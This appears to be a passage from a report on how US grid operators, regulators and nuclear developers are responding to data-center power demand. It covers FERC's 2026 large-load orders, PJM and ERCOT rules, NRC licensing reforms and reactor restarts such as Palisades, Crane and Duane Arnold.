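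SPP offers a faster study to customers that bring their own power plant. It accepts applications for these plants at any time and completes the main study in 90 days, plus 30 to 60 days for any restudy. The plant must be within two substations of the data center, and its output normally cannot exceed the data center's forecast demand in any hour. SPP can study it quickly because little of its power should travel far. The deposits are twice the usual amount, up to $500,000 for the largest plants, which is negligible compared with the cost of a gigawatt campus.

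The plant can be somewhat larger than the data center, to allow for breakdowns and reserves. The limit on its accredited capacity, the amount SPP counts on at times of greatest need, is at least 125% of the customer's demand, or 1,250 MW for a 1 GW campus. The fast connection expires five years after the plant opens, and an owner that wants to stay on the grid after that has to apply through the ordinary queue. The developer therefore gets an early start but risks a late or expensive long-term connection, which will matter to investors in a gas plant meant to run for 30 years.

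### The orders of June 18, 2026

FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, rather than the national rule that many had expected. The six are PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators in California, New York and New England, and together they serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. FERC gave each operator 60 days to show that its existing rules for large customers were adequate or to explain how it would change them.

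FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said that individual cases would be faster than a national rulemaking. Wilson and Li think they will also be easier to defend against the states, because FERC confined its orders to grid operators already under its authority. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the approach fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. However, FERC left the national proposal open for later use. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to produce them.

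The orders define a large customer as a new commercial or industrial site with peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. That is well above the 20 MW in Wright's proposal, but it still covers any site on the scale of frontier AI. If the grid operators adopt what FERC asked for, developers can expect four main changes:

- **Speed.** Planners would study a request within 60 to 90 days and accept applications at any time, though construction would take as long as before.
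- **Cost.** The utility acting for the data center would sign an agreement to make minimum payments toward grid upgrades, even if the campus uses less power than planned or never opens. The utility would probably ask the developer for a matching guarantee.
- **Firmness.** A data center willing to cut its demand at times could choose a more limited service, and could start on spare capacity while the utility finishes upgrades.
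- **New generation.** A plant close to the data center could go through a faster joint study, modeled on SPP's.

The last of these is an incentive. FERC did not require data centers to bring new power plants, but it ordered each grid operator to report on how it would find enough generation to supply them.

FERC also stated its legal position more firmly than before. It claimed exclusive authority over the terms of interstate transmission service for large customers, including the studies and the cost of grid upgrades found necessary in them. It left the states to decide retail prices, which companies may sell to retail customers, and where data centers go. A state can still refuse a site or charge data centers more than other customers, but on FERC's reading it cannot set the rules for PJM's transmission study.

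The six grid operators start from very different points. California's has no formal application process for transmission service, and the utilities there study new customers under their own requirements. SPP already had most of what FERC wanted. FERC told all six to avoid disrupting developers' existing deals, so the early effects will fall mainly on new projects. Utilities outside the six regions, including most of those in the Southeast, do not have to change anything.

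### PJM's failed plan for the shortage

Faster studies do little for a region that is short of power plants. PJM expects peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers. Its capacity auction for 2027 and 2028 fell 6.6 GW short of the target, according to Certrec, a compliance consultancy. PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could turn away large customers until it had enough supply for them. FERC denied the complaint on procedural grounds earlier in 2026 but acknowledged that the monitor had raised "very important issues," according to New York's reliability council (NYSRC, 2026).

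Instead, PJM proposed two ways to connect data centers when there isn't enough generation in place. Under the first, it would hold a special auction to buy power from new plants on long contracts. The governors of all 13 PJM states and the White House had called for such an auction in January 2026. They wanted utilities and other suppliers serving new data centers to pay for it, unless those data centers had secured their own new capacity or agreed to cut their demand.

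On September 29, FERC suspended PJM's auction plan for five months and opened a hearing on issues including how PJM would divide the cost, according to the Troutman Energy Report. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM had intended to start taking offers the next day and postponed the auction. FERC encouraged PJM to file an improved plan without waiting for the hearing to finish.

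PJM's second proposal would have let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply, provided they were the first to lose power when the region ran short. FERC rejected most of it on October 9, saying that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC did accept PJM's definition of a large customer and a registry to track such customers.

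FERC probably rejected the plan, despite ordering PJM in December to offer services that it can interrupt, because the plan reached into retail supply, which the states regulate. A co-located customer on non-firm service has chosen to buy interruptible transmission service, which FERC regulates. Under the rejected plan, PJM would have decided which retail customers to cut off, based on whether they had matching generation. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes that the outcome leaves the issue largely to the states.

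A developer in PJM has therefore avoided strong pressure to bring new generation, but has also lost a possible way to connect before that generation exists. PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. If each state writes its own rules on which data centers lose power first, a company with campuses in Ohio, Virginia and Pennsylvania may face three different sets of rules during the same emergency.

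### The filings of November 2026

FERC had offered the grid operators up to 90 extra days to respond to the June orders if they were preparing full proposals. Several used the time, and the major operators filed their plans on November 16. Patel (2026) counts five sets of reforms in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*.

PJM wants to study data centers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). This could be an improvement for a developer building a campus and a plant at the same time, since the first group of plants under PJM's current procedure spent about 15 months in studies alone. But for a data center that needs only a connection, a year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind. The other grid operators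 focus more on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own supply, and cost transparency.

These are proposals, and October's rejection gives developers a reason not to plan around them yet. New York's operator was also on a slower schedule, and in July was aiming to file its planning and market reforms around March 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Day Pitney.

### Texas and Senate Bill 6

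Texas has fewer jurisdictional problems because FERC has little authority there. The legislature can set the rules for transmission, retail service and emergencies in one law. It did so in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which applies to new customers of 75 MW or more.

Parts of the law target speculative requests. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and put up financial security. They must also disclose whether they have a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. That disclosure should help ERCOT remove duplicates from its forecasts, but it doesn't cover requests in other states.

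The curtailment rules resemble what PJM tried to introduce. When ERCOT runs so short of power that it has to order outages, utilities must be able to cut off large customers that connected after 2025. Before then, once ERCOT has used up most of the other resources available in the market, it can tell data centers that have enough backup generation to either use it or reduce their demand. The law also creates a voluntary program that pays large customers to reduce demand. A new data center in Texas can still buy electricity around the clock, but it has to plan for interruptions when power is very short.

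Senate Bill 6 also makes it harder to repeat Talen's original plan. If a new large customer wants to take power directly from an existing plant, the Public Utility Commission of Texas has 180 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions, such as requiring the plant to send power to the grid in an emergency. A developer that builds a new plant beside its data center avoids this review, so the law favors additional supply without requiring it.

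On June 18, 2026, the same day as FERC's orders, the Texas commission changed the studies as well, approving a plan for ERCOT to study eligible large customers as a group. Linklaters, a law firm, reports that ERCOT expected to begin with "Batch Zero" that summer and to take applications for the next batch in summer 2027, so a developer that missed the first batch may wait months to apply.

### Speed first, with the bill in dispute

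Federal officials have been fairly open about prioritizing speed. The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the June orders as a way to deliver "speed-to-power" while protecting other customers. Nearly every federal measure since October 2025 either shortens a study or lets a data center start before the grid is ready for its full demand. FERC has shown little interest in slowing data centers down, but it wants them to pay for the upgrades they cause and stay within their limits so the grid remains reliable.

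The unresolved disputes could still cause delay. Utilities, states or developers can challenge FERC's co-location decisions in federal court, and states that want to keep control have an obvious reason to contest its claim of exclusive authority over large-customer studies. The dispute over PJM's auction is more urgent, because until PJM and FERC agree on who pays for the new plants, developers in PJM's region cannot tell what relying on the grid will cost, and power companies have less reason to start building.

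## Nuclear licensing: what the regulator decides and how long it takes

A power company might build a reactor to ease a regional power shortage or to supply a data center next door. Besides a grid connection, the reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviews its safety and environmental effects.

In 2026, the NRC issued construction permits for three commercial power plants after reviews of 14 to 22 months. The reactor developer TerraPower is building one in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, plans another at Clinch River in Tennessee. The chemical company Dow and the reactor developer X-energy plan the third, Long Mott, in Texas. None is likely to produce electricity before about 2031, because the developers still have to build the plants, obtain operating licenses and, in two cases, secure a fuel that few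 suppliers can make.

### Three routes to a license

The routes are named after parts of the federal regulations. Under Part 50, the oldest, a company applies first for a construction permit and later for an operating license. It can start building before finishing the design, but the NRC may refuse to let it run the completed plant. Nearly all the reactors now operating in the United States were licensed this way.

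The NRC created Part 52 in 1989 to reduce that risk. A company applies for a combined license, which covers both construction and operation, and has to present an almost complete design at the start. It can save time by choosing a design the NRC has already certified or a site with an early site permit. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC checks the finished plant against a list of inspections and tests in the license.

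Only two reactors have begun operating under Part 52, both at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. Their owners applied in 2008, received licenses in 2012 and began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. The review took about four years and construction more than eleven. A licensed reactor may also go unbuilt, as Turkey Point 7 in Florida has. It received a combined license in 2018 and was the last commercial-scale reactor the NRC approved before 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026).

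Congress ordered the third route, Part 53, in 2019, and it is now part of the NRC's regulations. The older rules were mostly written for water-cooled reactors, so a company with a sodium-cooled or gas-cooled design has to request exemptions from requirements that make no sense for it. Under Part 53, the NRC sets results that any plant must achieve, such as keeping the public's radiation dose below a limit, and the company shows how its design achieves them. TerraPower, TVA and Dow applied under Part 50 before Part 53 was ready.

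### From application to construction permit

Much of the work happens before the official review period begins. The NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application* dates TVA's pre-application work from February 2022 to April 2025. In this phase, a company sends the NRC reports on single topics, such as fuel tests or methods for analyzing accidents, and the staff point out problems that would otherwise delay the application.

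The application has two main parts, a preliminary safety analysis report and an environmental report. NRC staff first check that it is complete enough to review, which took about two months for both Kemmerer and Clinch River. The NRC measures its review times from the date it accepts an application, so those times exclude both this check and the pre-application years.

In the safety review, staff examine the site's exposure to earthquakes, floods and nearby industrial accidents. They also examine how the reactor would shut down, stay cool without outside power and keep radioactive material from escaping. TerraPower and X-energy organized this part of their applications around a method the NRC endorsed in 2020. Engineers list chains of events, such as a pump failing and then a backup valve sticking, and estimate how often each would occur and what radiation dose it would give someone at the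 edge of the site. The more likely the event, the lower the permitted dose. A plant has to handle events expected once in 10,000 years using only its most reliable safety equipment, and engineers also analyze events as rare as about once in two million years.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, also examines the application. The staff then publish a safety evaluation and advise the commissioners, who decide. Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026) reports that the staff recommended a permit for Clinch River in June 2026. The commissioners issued it in September.

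Other staff carry out the environmental review, which covers water use, wildlife, historic sites, routine radioactive releases and other ways to supply the same energy. For a new power reactor, the NRC has traditionally written an environmental impact statement, which can run to hundreds of pages. For Long Mott, it wrote a shorter environmental assessment and found no significant impact, as gHale (2026) reports in *Construction Permit Approved for TX Nuclear Facility*. TVA had a head start because its early site permit, issued in 2019, had already settled many questions about the site.

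The law requires a hearing on every construction permit for a power reactor, even if nobody objects. The NRC held the one for Clinch River in Oak Ridge in August 2026, according to gHale's *Construction of Small Modular Reactor OK'd* (2026). A contested hearing takes place only if someone the plant could affect, such as a neighbor or a state, raises a specific objection and supports it with evidence. A panel of administrative judges usually hears these cases. At the operating license stage, a hearing takes place only if someone asks for one and qualifies.

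### What a construction permit leaves undecided

The NRC can issue a construction permit before the design is complete, but it needs reasonable assurance that the company will answer the remaining safety questions before it finishes the plant. The permit does not give final approval to any safety feature unless the company asks for that approval.

To get an operating license, the company submits a final safety analysis report with the completed design, the results of any remaining tests and the reactor's operating limits. It must also show that it has adequate security, trained operators and an emergency plan. NRC inspectors check the construction in the meantime.

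The size of the emergency planning zone at Long Mott is still an open question, and it matters to anyone who wants a reactor beside a data center. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the reactor's safety features are expected to support a zone of 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for a conventional reactor. A 400-meter zone would fit inside many industrial sites, while a 10-mile zone usually includes whole towns, whose local governments have to plan for an evacuation.

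### How Congress and the White House sped up reviews

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include efficient licensing. The act gives the NRC 25 months to decide on a combined license for a reactor that uses an already approved design and would be built on or next to an existing nuclear site.

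President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. It gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor of any type and 12 months to decide whether an existing one can keep running. If the 18 months apply separately to each application on the two-step route, the two reviews could still take three years together. An executive order cannot override the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC still has to make the same safety findings and hold the required hearings.

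The order also called for a complete rewrite of the NRC's regulations by late November 2026, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Newsroom America, a news site that republishes NRC announcements, lists many of the proposals. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the longest one.

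| Subject of the rule | Latest step |
|---|---|
| Test data from Energy Department and military reactors | Final; due to take effect in late November 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Final; due to take effect in early December 2026 |
| Role of the independent advisory committee | Direct final rule announced November 12 |
| Separate route for microreactors (Part 57) | Proposed May 1 |
| Plant security | Proposed in June |
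| Reactor licensing, in a 553-page package | Proposed by early July |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed in July |
| Radiation protection | Proposed by mid-September |
| Broader licensing and oversight requirements | Proposed in September |

The hearing rule could save the most time on a disputed project. Judges used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review before starting a hearing, and hearings often took years. Judges will now start as soon as practicable after they admit an objection. If the review and the hearing each took 12 months, an applicant would have waited 24 months under the old sequence. If the judges admitted an objection in month four and started immediately, they would finish in month 16. The NRC aims to complete most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month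 Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule applies only to hearing opportunities that open after it takes effect, so it came too late for the three construction permits but should cover disputes over the operating licenses.

Most of the other changes are still proposals, and they cannot explain why the 2026 reviews were quick. TerraPower's review began two months before the ADVANCE Act became law and a year before Trump signed the order. The years of preparation, the method the NRC endorsed in 2020, and pressure to meet the new deadlines probably account for some of the speed.

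### Reactors that the Energy Department or the military approves

The Energy Department and the military can approve certain reactors for their own purposes without an NRC license. On the day Trump signed the order about the NRC, he signed others that make more use of this power. One directs the Energy Department to speed up approval of test reactors, including some that private companies build outside the national laboratories. Another directs the department to approve privately funded reactors on its own land to supply AI data centers. A developer with a campus on one of those sites might therefore get nuclear power without an NRC license. Elsewhere, a company that wants to sell power from a reactor still needs one.

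Test results can help with that license. Under Trump's order, NRC reviews of designs the other agencies have tested should "focus solely on risks that may arise from new applications." The final rule is stricter. According to the NRC, a company can cite an earlier authorization as evidence that its design works, but it must show how that evidence meets NRC requirements and account for any changes in the design, the site or the hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order.

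Suppose a company runs a small test reactor in Idaho for six months and then wants to sell a version five times as powerful. The test may show that the reactor shuts down as predicted, but it cannot show how the larger version's steel will age over 40 years or how the building would behave at a site with stronger earthquakes. The NRC would still have to review both.

### The three permits of 2026

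| Project | Applied | Construction permit | NRC review, from acceptance | Capacity | Planned operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer (TerraPower) | March 2024 | March 4, 2026 | 22 months | 345 MW | 2031 |
| Clinch River (TVA) | May 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | 300 MW | December 2032, as of TVA's application |
| Long Mott (Dow and X-energy) | March 2025 | November 9, 2026 | about 18 months | up to 320 MW | early 2030s |

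The three plants total 965 MW, less than the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw today. Long Mott will mainly make steam for a chemical works, and the other two will supply utility customers. Their owners did not plan any of the three for data centers, but technology companies have signed contracts for later reactors, including some from the same developers.

The permit review can take up a small part of a reactor project's schedule, as it does at Clinch River. TVA started formal pre-application work there in February 2022, so the project will have taken nearly 11 years if the reactor opens in December 2032. Preparation took a little over three years, and the application and permit review took 16 months. The remaining time, a little over six years, is for construction, the operating license and testing.

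The time saved by the NRC's faster work depends on the schedule used for comparison. When TVA applied, the trade publication Utility Dive reported that the permit review could last into 2028 on the NRC's generic schedule, so TVA received its permit more than a year sooner than it might have. The NRC says it saved four months against its own schedule. S&P Global (2025) reported a 17-month schedule when the NRC accepted the application, which would make the saving closer to two and a half months.

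TVA has not yet used the time it gained. It has announced no construction date and is still negotiating with partners over who will bear the costs, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). A Canadian utility is already building this design at Darlington, Ontario, so TVA will at least not be the first.

The operating license may matter more to TVA's schedule. Utility Dive reported that the NRC can take up to 36 months to review an application and might not decide on TVA's until 2031 or early 2032. If TVA needs six months after the decision to load fuel and test the reactor, it would have to apply by June 2029 to open in December 2032, assuming a 36-month review. With an 18-month review, TVA could apply as late as December 2030, giving it more time to finish the design. But the reactor would open earlier only if TVA also built it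 faster.

TerraPower is the furthest along. It broke ground in June 2024, almost two years before it had a permit, because the NRC has no authority over some of the buildings. The design puts the reactor and generating equipment in separate parts of the site, partly so the company can build faster. TerraPower announced the official start of construction in April 2026.

Five months later, TerraPower lost its lead contractor, Bechtel. Meadows (2026) reports in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* that the two companies failed to agree on terms for the next phase and that TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October. TerraPower said in World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) that construction would stay on schedule. That schedule had already slipped. The Energy Department originally wanted the plant in 2027, Nuclear News in March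 2026 gave 2030 as the target for completion, and Bleizeffer (2026), in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project*, gives 2031 for the start of service. The NRC finished its review five months ahead of its original schedule, but a difficult search for a contractor could easily use up that time.

The permit gives Dow the option to build Long Mott, but Dow has not decided whether to do so. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and construction could begin later this decade. Until then it will work on the design, the suppliers and the operating license application.

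The developer of the hypothetical 1 GW campus wants to switch on the first machines in two years, and could not have relied on any of these plants even if the NRC had approved all three applications on the day it received them. Each needs several years of construction, and nobody has yet built a commercial version of TerraPower's or X-energy's design. Faster licensing will help more once companies can order a proven reactor and build it in three or four years, because an 18-month review would then be a much larger share of the total time.

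### Fuel supply

Clinch River will use ordinary reactor fuel, in which up to about 5% of the uranium is the type that splits easily. Kemmerer and Long Mott need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), in which that share is between 5% and 20%. In late 2022, TerraPower announced that Kemmerer would be delayed by at least two years because the only commercial HALEU supplier was Russian and TerraPower had stopped counting on it after Russia invaded Ukraine.

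X-energy also has to make the uranium into an unusual fuel, coating tiny grains in layers of carbon and ceramic and packing thousands of them into each ball-shaped "pebble." An X-energy subsidiary finished the main structure of a factory for these pebbles in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in September 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026). The NRC has already approved the factory, which is the first commercial-scale HALEU fuel plant in the country to receive that approval.

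The factory removes only one of the two shortages, because it shapes the fuel but does not enrich the uranium. American companies have so far produced HALEU only in small amounts. A fuel supplier can expand while a power company builds a reactor, so fuel may cause no delay. But if the fuel arrives a year late, a finished and licensed plant will stand idle for a year.

### The dispute over safety and speed

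Critics argue that the NRC is meeting its deadlines by postponing difficult questions. *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a complaint that the Long Mott approval meant "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date."

The regulations allow this, and the NRC licensed most of the existing fleet in the same two steps. The concern is more serious for new designs because some of the open questions affect the plant's basic structure. Conventional reactors have a thick, airtight containment building to hold radioactive material after an accident. X-energy relies mainly on the coating around each grain of fuel, and TerraPower also plans to do without a conventional containment. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of these designs, has objected to the lack of one at TerraPower's plant,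 where the sodium coolant can burn if it leaks into the air. If later tests show that the barriers are weaker than expected, a company can hardly add a containment building to a nearly finished plant. The NRC would have to choose between accepting the weakness and stranding a multibillion-dollar investment.

Supporters of the design answer that the fuel is well understood, and the Energy Department points to decades of its own research on coated fuel. The NRC has also acted late in construction before, halting safety-related work at the nearly complete Zimmer plant in Ohio in 1982 over poor quality control. The owners then converted the plant to coal. The case shows that the second step can work, though later commissions would prefer to avoid such an outcome.

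A second complaint is that fewer outsiders now check the staff's work. Under the rule announced in November, the advisory committee will focus on safety-significant issues, including technology that is "truly novel or noteworthy," a phrase from Trump's order. The three 2026 designs would probably still qualify, but the committee could overlook changes to an approved design for later plants if they look routine. Nieh said that the rule puts the committee's expertise where it matters most, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Both statements come from the NRC's announcement, and a member with doubts would not have expressed them there.

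The public also has less time to review the NRC's findings. The NRC released its final safety evaluation for Long Mott on October 30 and issued the permit ten days later. It has proposed narrowing environmental reviews and changing a rule that protects people from radiation. Trump's order told it to reconsider the assumption that even a very small dose adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Supporters of a change argue that harm at such doses is too small to measure and that companies spend heavily to avoid it. Opponents reply that a lack of proof of harm is a poor reason to expose workers and neighbors to more radiation.

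The third complaint is about the NRC's independence. Congress set up the NRC in the 1970s to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. Trump has required independent agencies to send major rules to the White House for review, and in June 2025 he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, years before Hanson's term ended. The commissioners now work under a president who wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 and has shown he is willing to fire a commissioner. This gives outsiders less reason to assume that the commissioners decide every case on its merits, even if they do.

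The NRC and the developers say faster reviews are not less rigorous. After the Long Mott decision, Nieh said the agency had proved it could do "rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines." X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, credited thorough work by the NRC and six years of reforms that Congress had ordered. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, also saw TerraPower's early approval as a sign that the agency had become more efficient without lowering its standards.

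A short review is weak evidence for either side. TVA spent three years preparing its application and chose a water-cooled design that draws on one the NRC already knew, so 14 months may have been plenty of time. TerraPower's reactor is far less familiar, and its review took eight months longer. The operating license reviews will be a better test of the critics' case, because the NRC will have the complete designs and the final test results. By then the companies will also have spent much more money, which will make it harder for the NRC to refuse them.

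## Reactor restarts and small modular reactor deals for data centers

Between 2024 and late 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed agreements for about 13 GW of American nuclear power, including options. More than a third would come from reactors that already run, and a similar share from designs that nobody has yet operated commercially. Most of the new electricity likely to arrive before 2030 will come from three closed plants that their owners are trying to reopen.

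### Four kinds of nuclear deal

News reports use the phrase "nuclear deal" for four arrangements that do very different things for the supply of electricity.

| Kind of deal | What the buyer's money does | New electricity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase from a running plant | Pays the owner for existing output | None, unless the plant would have closed | Amazon, 1,920 MW from Susquehanna |
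| Uprate | Pays for equipment that raises a plant's output | Only the increase | Google, 890 MW at 11 reactors |
| Restart | Helps repair and reopen a closed plant | The plant's whole output | Microsoft, 835 MW from Crane |
| New reactor | Funds development, and perhaps construction | The whole output, if anyone builds it | Meta, up to 2.8 GW from TerraPower |

A single announcement can combine power from existing plants, uprates and unbuilt reactors. In January 2026, Meta said its agreements with the power company Vistra and the reactor developers TerraPower and Oklo would support up to 6.6 GW by 2035. About 2.2 GW of that comes from two Vistra plants in Ohio that are already running, and 433 MW would come from uprates at those plants and a third in Pennsylvania. The other 4 GW depends on reactors that TerraPower and Oklo have not started building.

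Purchases from running plants are still common. Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, signed contracts for about 920 MW in the second quarter of 2026, and all but 30 MW will come from existing generation, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, argues that data centers would wait far too long if each had to bring a new power plant. That is a fair point about speed, but other customers were already using this electricity, and the region has to replace it if demand keeps growing. A purchase doesn't take power from other customers in this way if the plant would otherwise have shut down. Meta agreed in 2025 to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois from 2027, when a state subsidy that had kept it open runs out.

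An uprate adds supply without a new site. The operator either measures the reactor's heat output more precisely, so that it can run closer to its limit, or installs larger pumps and turbines and gets the NRC's permission to run the reactor at higher power. Most of this work has to wait for refueling shutdowns, which come every 18 to 24 months, so the extra megawatts arrive in steps. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) describes a 20-year purchase by Google that supports uprates at 11 reactors in PJM. Amazon signed a similar contract for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and the two contracts total almost 1.1 GW (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). Later in October, the Energy Department offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for 1.1 GW of uprates at eight plants (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers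 Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). The loan and the contracts probably cover largely the same projects, so adding their capacities together would count those projects twice.

### What a closed plant has to recover

When an owner permanently closes a reactor, it certifies to the NRC that it has removed the fuel, and its license then no longer allows it to load fuel. The license stays in force for the cleanup, so the owner can ask the NRC to change it back instead of applying for a new one. The NRC handles these requests with its existing procedures. NextEra, which owns Duane Arnold in Iowa, has applied to restore the plant's old operating conditions and update its emergency and security plans, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares Duane Arnold restart progress at public hearing* (2026).

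The condition of the equipment is harder to predict. Pipes and tubes can corrode in a plant that nobody has maintained for operation, and owners sometimes stop replacing parts in the years before a planned closure. Inspectors at Duane Arnold are checking the pumps, valves, piping and reactor vessel. The owner also has to hire several hundred people and train control-room operators, who need individual NRC licenses.

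Fuel is a smaller problem, because these plants use standard fuel that several suppliers make. Grid access can be a large problem. Other projects may have taken the available transmission capacity since the plant closed, and the owner may have to apply for a connection much as it would for a new plant.

| Plant | Capacity | Known cost | First target | Current target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | Federal loan of about $1.5 billion; total cost higher | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
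| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | $1.6 billion, with a $1 billion federal loan | 2028 | Second half of 2027, possibly without full grid access |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Federal loan of up to $1.9 billion | Late 2028 | First quarter of 2029 |

### Palisades: the license came first

The Palisades reactor closed in May 2022 and passed to Holtec, which had bought it to dismantle it but soon decided to reopen it. This is the first American attempt to restart a reactor that its owner had permanently closed. Two rural electricity cooperatives will buy the power, so Palisades is not a data center project.

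The NRC granted the main approvals in the summer of 2025, and Palisades returned to operating status that August, but a year later the reactor still had no fuel. Inspectors had found corrosion cracks in more than a thousand of the thin tubes in its steam generators, where water from the reactor heats the water that drives the turbine, and Holtec had to repair them. The company finished the last major projects only in mid-2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026).

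Fuel loading at Palisades began at the end of August 2026. Holtec stopped in September because a fuel assembly had tipped over after workers released it from the loading machine. Engineers had to design and build a tool to retrieve it. Combs (2026) reports in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* that the NRC agreed to the retrieval in mid-October. On October 29, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plant might restart by the end of November, according to Carmody and Smith (2026) in *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*.

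Palisades had not restarted by November 30, though Holtec had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor vessel. Holtec still had to finish some work, test the safety systems, heat the plant to operating temperature and start the nuclear reaction before connecting the generator to the grid, as World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) explains. A restart in December is possible, but one more surprise would push it into 2027. Since August 2025, the restart date has depended on repairs and testing, and a faster NRC decision would have made little difference.

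### Crane: two dates for one reactor

Crane is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. It closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Microsoft signed a 20-year contract in 2024 for all the electricity the plant produces, and Constellation then moved its restart target from 2028 to 2027.

The nuclear work on the Crane restart has gone well. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026, and Constellation said the project was ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The NRC still had to approve an exemption and three license amendments before the plant could start in 2027.

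The grid connection caused more trouble. PJM agreed that Crane could connect in 2027 but found that the lines could not carry its full output at all times until other companies finished a set of transmission projects. These include hundreds of miles of new high-voltage line, some of it as far away as West Virginia. RTO Insider's *Constellation Asks FERC for PJM Tariff Waivers for Crane* (2026) reports that the projects have completion dates as late as December 2030 and that many were already years late. PJM's preliminary estimate for full delivery was 2031.

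The date Crane restarts and the date it can deliver its full output therefore depend on different things. PJM grants a plant "capacity interconnection rights" when the grid can deliver its output in the hours of greatest need. Without them, Crane could still sell energy whenever the lines had room, but it could not sell capacity, the promise to be available in a shortage. At the price in PJM's auction for 2027 and 2028, about $333 per megawatt per day, capacity rights for the whole plant would be worth roughly $100 million a year. Constellation told FERC that running at reduced power for long periods would also increase vibration and wear.

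Constellation found a way around most of the problem by transferring rights from another plant. It owns two old gas and oil units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, which it had planned to close in May 2025. The Energy Department has ordered them to keep running, but under those orders they do not count as capacity, so Constellation does not need their 760 MW of rights there. On June 1, 2026, FERC let Constellation move the rights to Crane, over the objections of PJM's market monitor. FERC said the transfer could "enable Crane to be fully operational before December 31, 2030," Utility Dive reports. That date is uncertain because PJM still has to work out which of the distant lines Crane needs.

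If the transfer works as Constellation hopes, Crane's start date will depend on the remaining repairs and the NRC's approvals, and much less on the grid. If it does not, Crane may have limited access to the grid for three years or more. Microsoft's data centers would keep running either way, because the contract covers sites across PJM that draw their power from the grid. But limited access for Crane would leave PJM with less supply to count on in a shortage. Once the Eddystone units close, the region will have only 75 MW more capacity than it has now, because Crane's 835 MW will have replaced 760 MW of old plant.

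### Duane Arnold: a year between approval and restart

A windstorm wrecked the cooling towers at Duane Arnold in August 2020, two months before NextEra had planned to close the plant. Google has agreed to buy most of the plant's output for 25 years, and a local cooperative will take the rest. Google also paid for the early work on the NRC application, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026).

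Most of the other permissions are in place. The county rezoned the site in January 2026, and the state utilities commission approved the restart in June. The Department of Energy announced the federal loan in September (*Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*, 2026). *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9B to help restart Duane Arnold* (Billingham, 2026) describes the loan as the last financing the project needed.

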